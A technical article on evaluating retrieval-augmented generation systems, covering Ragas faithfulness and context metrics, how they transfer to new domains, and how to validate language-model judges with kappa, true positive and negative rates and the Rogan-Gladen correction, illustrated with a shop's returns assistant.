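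Ragas also has a score that rewards putting relevant passages near the top. *Context Precision* defines it as the average of precision@k over the positions that hold a relevant passage. For the headphones question, precision is 1 at the first position and 0.67 at the third, so the score is 0.83. Because the average covers only relevant passages that the search found, missing ones don't lower it. A search that returned one of the two headphones passages first and missed the other would score a perfect 1. Teams that use this score should also report recall.

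### Where the query-document pairs come from

Each retrieval test case pairs a question with the passages that answer it. The shop can't take these pairs from a public test set, because their answers are in passages the shop doesn't have. Even the shop's own pairs can go out of date, such as when the shop rewrites its policy or divides the policy into passages differently.

To generate pairs, a team can use hamel.dev's method of taking a document from the collection, extracting its key facts, and having a model write questions that those facts would answer. The source document then serves as the right result, so nobody has to search the collection by hand. The rules that Es and colleagues gave ChatGPT for their Wikipedia questions are a reasonable starting point. Each question had to be fully answerable from the passage, moderately difficult, and about something non-trivial, and it could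 not use phrases such as "provided context". Ordinary code can then compare the identifiers of the retrieved passages with those of the right ones, without a judge.

A person should check generated pairs for several weaknesses. A model given a passage about "unopened merchandise" tends to reuse that phrase in its question, which makes the question easier to match than a customer's "can I send these back?" A second passage may answer the question equally well but count as a miss because the question was written from the first. And if the old 60-day policy is still in the collection, the generator may write a question from it, and the test would then count retrieving the old policy as correct.

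Some metrics use reference answers instead of pairs. Ragas' context recall measures how much of the relevant information in a reference answer also appears in the retrieved passages. According to NVIDIA's *RAG Evaluation Metrics*, context recall and context precision both need a reference, while context relevance needs only the question and the passages. With reference answers, someone has to write answers instead of labelling passages, and both tasks require knowledge of the application. Ragas also has a version of context precision that needs no reference and scores each passage by whether it was useful for the answer the system gave. In the kettle example, the old policy would count as useful because the wrong answer came from it.

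### What has changed since 2023

Current versions of Ragas still use the split-and-check procedure for faithfulness, but with different prompts. A post on Qiita, a Japanese site for programmers, reproduces the splitting prompt from version 0.3. Unlike the 2023 prompt, it requires statements to be fully understandable by themselves and contain no pronouns, because a judge can't check "It takes five days" without knowing what "it" is. For the checking step, teams can now replace the language model with HHEM-2.1-Open, a small, free classifier that the company Vectara trained to detect unsupported text, according to Ragas' guide to faithfulness.

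Teams can also rewrite both prompts. According to Ragas' *Modifying prompts in metrics*, a prompt suited to the domain can improve accuracy by 10–20%. The shop might add an example showing that a policy about "unopened" goods does not support a statement about "unused" ones. This keeps the definition of faithfulness but changes the scoring procedure.

Answer relevance has gained a rule about evasive replies. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* documents a metric that mirrors the later Ragas logic and scores an answer 0 if the judge finds it noncommittal in every round of generated questions. This penalizes an assistant for dodging a question that the policy answers, but it may also give 0 to "The policy doesn't say", which is the right reply when the policy doesn't cover the question.

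Context relevance has changed most. Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* describes a version in which the judge rates the whole context 0, 1 or 2 under two differently worded prompts, instead of counting sentences. The software then halves each rating and averages the two. Ragas made the change to improve reliability and lower cost. The ten-sentence passage with two useful sentences scored 0.2 under the old formula, but could score 1 under the new one if those two sentences fully answer the question. Snyk, a security company, lists 88 versions of the library up to 0.4.3, released in January 2026, so a reported score should always include the version number.

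Ragas offers a similar shortcut for the answer, called response groundedness, which rates the whole answer as unsupported, partly supported or fully supported. The headphones answer would probably be rated partly supported, which scores 0.5, and so would an answer with nine supported statements out of ten. Response groundedness uses fewer tokens than faithfulness, but it doesn't show which statements are unsupported.

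Several products besides Haystack and DeepEval have their own versions of faithfulness. DataRobot's test gives 1 to a fully supported answer and 0 to any other, so the headphones answer would get 0. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* describes the score as the number of contradicting statements divided by the total number of statements, which, taken literally, would make a higher score worse. HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric* describes a method with three verdicts: supported, contradicted, and impossible to verify. The third verdict helps the shop because a promise the policy doesn't mention needs a different fix from one it forbids.

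An assistant can score 1 on faithfulness by making a single supported statement and omitting everything else the customer needed. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures how many of the facts in a reference the answer covers, and whether the sources it cites support the statements attached to them. The paper scores individual statements because scoring whole sentences can penalise a sentence for one unsupported part, and so reward short, unnatural sentences.

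They also found that Ragas and two other text-based metrics agreed poorly with human judgements when adapted to RAG systems that answer from videos. These systems still have a question, a context and an answer, but the judge has to find the evidence in pictures and sound, and there are no sentences to count for the 2023 context relevance formula.

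## How faithfulness scores hold up in new domains and with incomplete documents

Faithfulness is the strongest candidate for a quality metric that transfers between RAG systems. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues observe that models still frequently add unsupported or contradictory claims even when they have relevant documents, so there are many errors for the metric to detect. But the 2023 validation used only questions that its Wikipedia pages could answer, and a product's documents often cover only part of a question.

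A 2024 telecom study by Roychowdhury and colleagues was an early test of faithfulness scores outside Wikipedia. Experts marked answers right or wrong, and the researchers concluded that faithfulness generally agreed with manual review. For one model, though, 74% of the answers that scored above 0.7 on faithfulness were correct, compared with 87% of those that scored above 0.7 on factual correctness, which needs a reference answer.

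### Honest statements that lower the score

Two of the three statements in the support assistant's answer about the headphones were supported, so F was 0.67. Suppose the assistant adds, "I cannot see your order date." This is true, and it lets the customer know to check whether the 30 days have passed. But the returns policy doesn't cover what the assistant can see, so a strict judge marks the statement as unsupported, and F falls to 2/4, or 0.50.

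Suppose the shop fixes the original fault, and the assistant says, "I don't know when the money will arrive," instead of promising it within five working days. Two of the three statements still have support, so F stays at 0.67 despite the improvement. Deleting the honest sentence would raise F to 1.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested questions that the documents only partly cover. (Vahid Mohammadi is an independent researcher, not the lead author of the agent survey cited earlier.) The pilot pairs each of five three-part questions on immigration, education and software with six reference texts, for a total of 30 cases. Each text covers one, two or all three parts of its question. One text says that visa applicants must pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement as they do, but not what the payment covers. A model may infer, without support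 from the text, that healthcare is free for the whole family.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times. Without an instruction to stay within the text, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the text didn't cover, and Llama did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence instructing the models to answer only from the text and flag anything it didn't cover. Haiku's rate fell to 0% and Llama's to 6%.

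It was therefore easy to get responses that correctly withheld an answer, but Ragas penalised them. Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand and found no unsupported claims in five of them. Ragas scored all 20 below 1, and no pass mark separated those five from the other 15. It counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

If any score below 1 counts as a fault, Ragas matched the labels on 15 of the 20 responses, the same 15 that a grader would have matched by marking every response as faulty. Mohammadi's own judge, whose instructions allowed for correct withholding, matched 19.

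The pilot is small, and its author wrote the cases and labelling rules and did all the labelling. The 20 responses came from an earlier version of the dataset. With only five clean responses, the results can't rule out that Ragas would pass up to about half of such responses elsewhere. Still, a larger sample would only change the estimate of how often the problem occurs, not remove it, because it comes from how faithfulness is defined. Mohammadi doesn't call it a flaw in Ragas, but considers such metrics unsuitable when withholding is the right behaviour.

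In other studies, an honest reply that the text lacks the answer may be scored as unsupported, scored as supported or left out altogether. In the telecom study, two replies began "NO ANSWER FOUND". The judge gave one a faithfulness score of 0 and the other 1, because in the second case it judged that the text did lack the information. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, left unanswerable questions out of their validation, reasoning that an abstention contains no factual statement to verify.

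One of DeepEval's two rules counts only contradictions, so it would pass both the sentence about the order date and the invented five-day promise. Mohammadi addresses this by grading each part of a question separately, with different verdicts for a correct answer, a correct answer with an unsupported addition, correctly withholding an answer, an unsupported claim and needlessly withholding an answer. The shop could use these verdicts, but someone who knows the policy would have to mark which parts of each test question it covers.

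### Agreement when almost everything is supported

Rehman and colleagues rebuilt four Ragas metrics in R and compared the results with the judgments of two human annotators. They wrote 30 questions on each of three texts: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media in education, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o mini answered the questions, split its answers into 383 statements and judged whether the retrieved passages supported each one. The annotators then judged the same statements without seeing the model's verdicts, so the study tests how well the model checks statements but not how well it splits answers into them.

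In the table, kappa is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column uses the annotators' agreement and kappa to estimate how often a judge that marked every statement as supported would have matched the annotators.

| Text | Statements | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Agreement of judge with annotators (kappa) | Agreement if every verdict were "supported" |
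|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 95.4% (0.60) | 90.1% (0.26) | About 94% |
| Policy brief | 175 | 95.4% (0.62) | 93.1% (−0.01) | About 94% |
| *Alice* | 77 | 96.1% (0.75) | 90.3% (0.30) | About 92% |

Rehman and colleagues describe the judge's agreement with the annotators as very strong. They rely on the raw percentages and on a second coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which stays high when one label dominates. They attribute the low kappas to the rarity of unsupported statements. This is only part of the explanation, because the two annotators faced the same imbalance and still reached 0.60 to 0.75. In all three texts, a judge that approved everything would have matched them more often than GPT-4o mini did. A shop uses the metric to find the occasional invented promise, and on that task the judge did poorly. (GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so a current one may do better.)

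The same difficulty appears in a working product, the Danish National Encyclopedia's question-answering system, which searches about 240,000 articles. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied it in *The Coverage Illusion*, using a judge that rated the faithfulness of each whole answer from 1 to 5 instead of computing the share of supported statements. Three people rated 100 of the answers on the same scale.

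The human ratings averaged 4.78 out of 5, and the judge's averaged 4.82. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.59. But agreement among the three human raters was only 0.01 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can handle more than two raters.

Hussain and Nielbo blame a ceiling effect, which occurs when nearly all ratings sit at the top of the scale. Suppose two people each rate 100 answers, giving 95 of them a 5 and the other five a 4, and never give a 4 to the same answer. They agree on 90 answers. They would also have agreed on about 90 if they had assigned those ratings at random, so alpha is close to zero. If each had rated half the answers good and half bad, and they had still agreed on 90, alpha would be about 0.8, because chance would produce agreement on only about 50.

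The ceiling effect explains how a few disagreements can sharply lower alpha. Hussain and Nielbo also write that even perfectly consistent annotators would score near zero, which is wrong. Alpha would be 1 if the annotators had given their few low marks to the same answers, and undefined if every rating were identical. The alpha of 0.01 suggests that the annotators didn't agree on which answers were weaker.

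This makes the correlation of 0.59 with the judge puzzling, because an average of unrelated ratings should not correlate well with anything. Perhaps one annotator noticed faults that the other two missed and the judge detected the same ones, but the averages don't show whether this happened. For the other two measures, the ratings were more spread out and agreement was better, with an alpha of 0.50 for answer relevance and 0.60 for retrieval quality.

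The encyclopedia's answers may well be almost always faithful, but a sample with hardly any unfaithful answers can't show whether a judge would catch one. A team in this position needs to add answers with known faults to its sample before it trusts the judge.

### Better agreement on more varied answers

Faithfulness scores agreed best with expert ratings in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026), which tested 450 configurations of RAG systems. The study scored faithfulness with Ragas, using GPT-5.1 as the judge. To check these scores, two experts independently rated 50 answers from 0 to 1. The Ragas scores had correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 with the two experts' ratings, and the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with each other.

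The experts' scores averaged 0.75 and 0.70, well below the ceiling, with standard deviations of about 0.25, so the answers differed enough to test the judge. Despite the high correlation, Ragas was within 0.1 of the first expert on only 54% of answers, while the two experts were within 0.1 of each other on 80%. An error of 0.1 could easily put an answer on the wrong side of a pass mark of 0.95.

The 50 questions came from three public datasets based on Wikipedia, so this result confirms the 2023 finding with a much better model but on similar material. It gives little evidence about returns policies or telecom standards. Levy and colleagues also say their sample is too small to validate the ranking of their configurations.

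### Changing the judge or the answer prompt

In Mohammadi's pilot, the measured difference between two models depended on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku handled 54% of the question parts correctly and Llama 44%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1 to 19 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same responses, Haiku's score dropped to 30% and Llama's to 32%, and the interval was −11 to +8 points, which includes zero.

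Sonnet found more unsupported additions in both models' answers, but the increase was larger for Haiku's. Haiku might have favoured its own writing, but the two models also write differently, and Mohammadi says the data can't separate these explanations. This grading used Mohammadi's verdicts rather than the Ragas formula, but both depend on a judge deciding what a text supports.

When Hussain and Nielbo repeated their encyclopedia evaluation with a second judge, the five search methods kept the same order on faithfulness. But the second judge lowered every method's score by more than 0.11 points, the gap between the best and worst methods under the first judge. A team that changed judges between two tests could mistake the lower scores for a decline in its product.

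Levy and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges on 80 answers. The judges' average scores were close, at 0.88 and 0.86, but their scores for the same answer were within 0.1 of each other only 66% of the time. An average over many answers is therefore safer to use than a single answer's score.

The instructions given to the answering model also affect the score. Levy and colleagues had a model answer the same 50 questions from the same passages under three prompts:

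| Prompt | Average length in tokens | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one short sentence | 40 | 0.82 |
| Answer from the context | 62 | 0.86 |
| Answer in detail with supporting facts | 249 | 0.64 |

Across all 150 answers, each additional 100 tokens was associated with a drop of about 0.13 in the faithfulness score. Longer answers contain more statements, so they have more chances to go beyond the passages. The drop may reflect real faults, but it means a pass mark set for a terse search tool won't suit an assistant that explains its answers.

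Small differences between systems may not hold up under a different evaluation method either. Levy and colleagues had two language models compare answers from 12 similar configurations in pairs, mostly pairs with close Ragas scores. Of these comparisons, 79% ended in ties, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.36 with the Ragas ranking. They therefore rely on faithfulness to separate broad groups of configurations, not to rank those within a group.

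### Different failures behind the same score

Even an accurate faithfulness score doesn't show what went wrong. hamel.dev's *How should I approach evaluating my RAG system?* gives the example of a medical system that confuses drug doses for adults and children. Suppose a parent asks about a child's dose, and the system retrieves a passage about adults and repeats the adult dose without saying it is for adults. The passage supports the statement, so F = 1. If the system instead presents the figure as the child's dose, F falls, but only as much as it would for any other unsupported statement.

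A legal application that confuses jurisdictions has the same problem. Both need a separate test of whether the patient group or jurisdiction in the question matches the one in the source. According to hamel.dev, the only way to find such patterns is to review actual failures systematically.

Overstatement is another fault that a general score can hide. After Mohammadi told the models to stay within the text, most of the remaining failures were overstatements of it. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", which could lead a student to rule out a programme that accepts a lower score. These cases were hard to grade. In the last round of labelling, Mohammadi and the Haiku judge agreed on 20 of 30 question parts, and most disagreements were over covered parts where Mohammadi found an unsupported addition and the judge did not.

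Faithfulness also says little about the search. Across 113 configurations, Levy and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01 between faithfulness and retrieval quality.

Faithfulness needs a different definition for an agent that searches several times, because there is no longer one context and one answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) splits it into three measures: whether each search follows from the agent's reasoning, whether the reasoning uses what the search returned, and whether the final answer follows from the reasoning. Two agents had almost the same accuracy on a set of real search-engine questions, 48% and 47%, but a judge found that the first agent's reasoning used the retrieved information properly in 69% of cases and the second's in only 26%. A single score for the final answer would not have shown where the second agent went wrong.

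### Which parts of the metric transferred

| Study | Definition | Scoring procedure | Test cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roychowdhury and colleagues, telecom | Yes, except for abstentions | Mostly | No, experts wrote new ones | 0.7 let through many wrong answers |
| Rehman and colleagues, three texts | Yes, with abstentions left out | Weak on unsupported statements | No, the researchers wrote new ones | Not tested |
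| Hussain and Nielbo, encyclopedia | In spirit, as a rating from 1 to 5 | Unproven, with too few bad answers | No, real queries differed from generated ones | Not tested |
| Levy and colleagues, Wikipedia questions | Yes | Yes for averages, less so for single answers | Yes, from public sets | Unstable across answer prompts |
| Mohammadi, partly covered questions | No, it penalises withholding | No | No, written for the pilot | None worked |
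| Zhou and colleagues, search agents | No, it became three measures | Rebuilt for each measure | Yes, from public sets | Not tested |

The definition of faithfulness transferred when a system answered from a single set of passages and its documents covered the question. It failed when the right response was to withhold part of the answer, which is common in customer service, where policies have gaps and the assistant can't see everything. A team can tell which case applies by reading a few dozen of its system's answers and counting how many correctly say that something is unknown.

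The scoring procedure transferred less reliably. The evidence supporting it is strongest for average scores over varied answers on familiar material. It is weakest for detecting the rare unsupported statements in a system that mostly works, which are the ones a mature product most needs to catch.

Test cases transferred only where researchers were studying general methods rather than a particular product. Hussain and Nielbo show the risk of replacing real queries with generated ones. They compared ordinary search of an encyclopedia with a costlier method, in which a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system searches for similar text. On keyword queries generated by a model, this method raised the share of queries that found any documents by 32.9 percentage points. On real users' queries, it raised the share by only 14.2 points. Testing only on the generated queries would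 have led the encyclopedia's owner to expect more than twice the gain found on real ones.

None of the studies provides a passing score that another team could adopt. The shop can sensibly use faithfulness scores to compare versions of the same assistant, keeping the judge, the answer prompt and the test questions fixed, and read the answers whose scores drop.

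## Language models as graders and what must be rechecked for each application

A team can use a judge to check many criteria besides faithfulness, such as whether a reply was rude or whether the assistant should have passed a customer to a human. The technique transfers easily because the team only has to write new instructions, without training a new model. But a new application changes the texts the judge reads, and usually the criterion as well, so the team has to measure the judge's accuracy again.

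### Criterion, evidence and verdict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents a judge as a function, J(x, c) = y, where x is the item, c is the criterion and y is the verdict. The item has to include whatever evidence the verdict depends on. For example, if the shop wants to catch promises that its returns policy doesn't support, the criterion is whether the reply promises anything beyond the policy, the item contains the reply and the policy text, and the verdict is pass or fail.

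If a criterion is vague, such as whether the reply is helpful, the judge has to use its own standard. A judge with too little evidence has to guess at some verdicts, but too much evidence can also make its verdicts worse. hamel.dev recommends giving each judge only the parts of the trace it needs and testing that choice against human labels. It also recommends pass or fail over a scale from 1 to 5, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4.

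### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, has this formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, the share of items on which both raters gave the same verdict, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random but kept their overall rate of each verdict.

Suppose an expert and a judge each fail 10 of the same 100 replies, and five of those replies are failed by both. They agree on those five failures and on 85 passes, so p_o = 0.90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. A judge that passed every reply would also agree with the expert 90% of the time, but its κ would be 0.

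### How 21 judges performed on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. On all three of its benchmarks, the judge compares two answers. MT-Bench records which chatbot reply people preferred, JudgeBench has objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and RewardBench pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one. The table shows κ for four of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

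| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. (The paper's abstract says the largest shift was 14, but its table of ranks shows 15.) Ranks exaggerate some of these changes, because all 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench and a tiny difference could move a judge several places. But Llama's fall also reflected a large difference in accuracy. It matched the correct answer on only 66% of JudgeBench items, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on 96%. A team that had chosen Llama for its good record on human preferences would have had a poor judge of correctness.

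The two strongest models stayed near the top throughout, so a strong model is a sensible first choice for a judge. The shop still can't tell from this how many invented promises the judge will miss.

Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, and they attribute the gap to chance. But they excluded comparisons that people called a tie from raw agreement and included them in κ, with a tie as a third possible verdict, so the two figures cover different items.

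For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 84.9% and κ was 0.511. The paper puts chance agreement at about one third. If the 84.9% had covered every comparison, κ would have been (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.77. A κ of 0.511 implies that agreement was only about 67% with ties included. Leaving out ties therefore explains about half of the 34-point gap between raw agreement and κ. The lower agreement with ties included also suggests that the judge often picked a winner where people saw none, a weakness unrelated to chance agreement.

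### Stable judges with biased verdicts

Repeating a test shows whether a judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time. Norman and colleagues measured position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, by showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, so they report how far each judge's rate of choosing it was from 0.5. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, the highest of any judge they tested for consistency, but its position bias was 0.192, the worst of all 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a self-agreement score of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

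Position bias can also grow when the task gets harder. Swapping the order of the two answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 8% of items in MT-Bench and 25% in the harder JudgeBench. A team comparing two versions of its assistant should therefore run each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Grading one reply at a time avoids position bias, but the judge can still be consistently too lenient or too strict.

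Older studies found that language-model judges favoured long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias. For every judge, the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011, though they tested only one set of instructions. The human labels may be a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only surface features of the answers and reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. High agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge applies the criterion.

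Chen and colleagues tested that understanding more directly by editing scientific claims and asking seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed what the claim asserted, and human annotators confirmed that these should change the verdict. When set to be similarly steady, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed what the claim asserted.

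The judges detected exaggerated scope more often than exaggerated certainty. In the shop's replies, they would be more likely to detect "some refunds" becoming "all refunds" than "should arrive by Friday" becoming "will arrive by Friday". The experiment used scientific claims, so its percentages may not apply to customer service. But these errors resemble the overstatements that were hard to grade in Mohammadi's pilot, and a shop can easily test whether its judge detects them by making such edits to its own replies.

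### Accuracy by task, catalogue and labeller

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 language datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators (κ) ranged from 0.84 on a test of instruction following to −0.24 on one of the safety datasets, where it agreed with them less often than expected by chance. No model was best at judging every quality.

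Some of this variation comes from the tasks themselves. On that safety dataset, individual people agreed with the combined human verdict at a κ of only 0.27. Models also sometimes refused to judge sensitive material, and the researchers replaced invalid replies with random verdicts. On a dataset about the factual consistency of summaries, GPT-4o reached 0.72, close to the human figure of 0.74. These models are old, but the recommendation to validate a judge on each task still fits the newer results from Norman and colleagues.

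A judge's accuracy can vary between domains even when the model and the criterion stay the same. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to decide whether items recommended by four models, including Sonnet itself, existed in a catalogue. Compared with 201 human labels, the judge was wrong on 2.3% of films, 7.5% of local businesses and 21.8% of toys. The difference may arise because film titles are short and famous, while many of the toys are obscure. A team that validated this judge only on films would get an error rate more than nine times as high on toys.

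Who supplies the labels matters as much. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Across four qualities, the judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so they weren't rating at random. They were consistently measuring something different from the experts, whose ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did.

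As Narayanan increased the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero. The experts had seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones, so the groups differed in procedure as well as expertise. Bavaresco and colleagues found higher correlations with non-experts than with experts, but they compared averages across datasets. The claim that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little without information about who those humans were.

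### Validating a judge for one application

The shop's labels should come from someone who knows what a good reply is, such as a returns specialist. hamel.dev recommends having one domain expert mark 100 to 200 outputs as pass or fail for each failure mode, then dividing them into three sets:

- 10–20% supply examples for the judge's prompt.
- 40–45% form a development set, which the team uses to find disagreements and improve the prompt.
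- 40–45% form a test set, which the team leaves untouched until the judge is finished.

With 200 labels, that could mean 30, 85 and 85. The separate test set matters because each revision fits the prompt more closely to the development examples, so the judge's score on them becomes too optimistic. These numbers are rules of thumb from practitioners, and no controlled experiment supports them.

The test produces two rates, where "positive" means a failure. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good outputs that it passes. If the expert finds 40 failures and 40 good outputs, and the judge flags 32 of the failures and passes 38 of the good outputs, TPR is 80% and TNR is 95%.

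The two rates are more useful here than κ, which depends on how common failures are. A judge with the same rates has a κ of 0.75 if half the replies are failures, but 0.55 if only 5% are.

Because each rate covers only one kind of output, the team can also include more failures than occur in normal use. Those failures must not come only from replies the judge flagged, since that would hide the failures it misses. Ravikumar made a similar mistake in an early round of labelling, when the human labeller saw only catalogue entries that the matching software under test had found. The software therefore appeared to miss nothing, and Ravikumar discarded the labels. The expert should also give their own verdict before seeing the judge's.

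A product that rarely fails may not supply 40 real failures. Dejl and Pearson (2026), in *EvalSense*, describe a tool from NHS England that creates artificial ones by damaging good outputs. They had models write clinical notes from 120 doctor-patient conversations, then made copies with harmless rewording, small factual changes or large ones. The judges ranked these three levels almost perfectly, with average correlations of 0.92 to 0.999, compared with 0.43 for BERTScore. This is a useful first check, but ranking these levels is easier than finding one subtle error in a single note.

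The same study shows why a team has to repeat validation when it changes the judge. Notes written by the model Gemma 3 12B scored 0.929 with one judge and a brief prompt, but 0.665 with another judge and a detailed prompt. Part of that gap came from the prompt wording, because the second judge gave the same notes 0.777 with the brief prompt. With a pass mark of 0.8, the notes would have passed under the first setup and failed under the second.

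The judge's model family may also affect the result. In Dejl and Pearson's study, the Gemma and Qwen judges each ranked a model from their own family first, but the Llama judge ranked the Llama model last. According to hamel.dev, using the same model for the application and the judge is usually fine if the judge's true positive and true negative rates are good enough.

The work needed after a change depends on what changed:

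| Change | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|
| New judge model, or new wording for the same criterion | Run the judge again on the outputs the expert has already labelled |
| New criterion, such as a shorter return period | Have the expert relabel the affected outputs, then run the judge again |
| New model or prompt in the application | Have the expert label some of the new outputs |
| New application | Collect new labels from someone who knows that application |

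Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, so a team should also rerun the judge on its labelled outputs from time to time. If the team keeps adjusting the judge's prompt after each result, it will eventually need a new test set.

### Correcting the failure rate

A judge's mistakes distort the failure rate it reports. Let p be the true failure rate. The judge flags a share TPR of the real failures, and it wrongly flags a share 1 − TNR of the good replies:

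observed = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

observed = p × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR)

and therefore:

p = (observed − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Its formula estimates the share of correct answers, so anyone using it to estimate the share of failures has to swap the two rates.

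Suppose a judge flags 120 of 1,000 replies, an observed failure rate of 12%. With a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95:

p = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 9.3%

With a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.90, the same 12% gives a much lower rate:

p = (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 4%

| | TPR 0.80, TNR 0.95 | TPR 0.60, TNR 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Real failures among them | About 75 | 24 |
| False alarms among them | About 45 | 96 |
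| Failures the judge missed | About 19 | 16 |

Two shops could therefore both report a 12% failure rate even though one has more than twice as many failures as the other. The correction improves only the estimate of the overall rate and doesn't show which of the 120 flags are wrong.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad replies equally often. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and 10 points when J is 0.10.

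The corrected rate is also sensitive to small errors in the TNR when the observed rate is close to the false-alarm rate, as it often is in a product that mostly works. In the first example above, a TNR of 0.98 instead of 0.95 would raise the corrected rate from 9.3% to 12.8%, and a TNR of 0.90 would lower it to 2.9%. Forty labelled replies are too few to distinguish these TNRs reliably.

If the observed rate is below 1 − TNR, the corrected rate is negative. Three of Ravikumar's four corrected rates for films were negative, and the film sample contained only three labelled items from outside the catalogue. A negative rate is a sign of too few labels or an outdated TNR, and a team shouldn't report it as zero failures.

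Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. With failures as positives, it is:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m_f + (1 − p)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m_g] / J²

Here n is the number of replies the judge graded, and m_f and m_g are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled good replies. With 1,000 graded replies and 40 labels of each kind, the 9.3% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 18%. Labelling 160 more good replies would narrow the interval to about 4.5% to 14%, but labelling 160 more failures would hardly change it. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's false-alarm rate, which is estimated from the labelled good replies.

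For a single estimate, the shop could do just as well without the judge. If the expert labelled 200 random replies and found the same failure rate, the interval would be about 5% to 13%. The judge becomes worthwhile when the shop wants a new estimate every week and can reuse the same TPR and TNR.

The statisticians' assumptions matter most in that reuse. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when failures become more or less common, provided TPR and TNR stay the same. When they don't, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can make a comparison between models less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind, with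 a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so one pair of rates couldn't describe both. Using separate rates gave an interval from about −64 to +53 points, which reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with its confidence interval, before comparing corrected scores. For the shop, this means validating the judge on replies from both the old and the new assistant before deciding which one fails less often.

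Published work doesn't always make this check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one sensitivity and one specificity to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper acknowledges that it didn't test whether the same error rates apply to those pairs.

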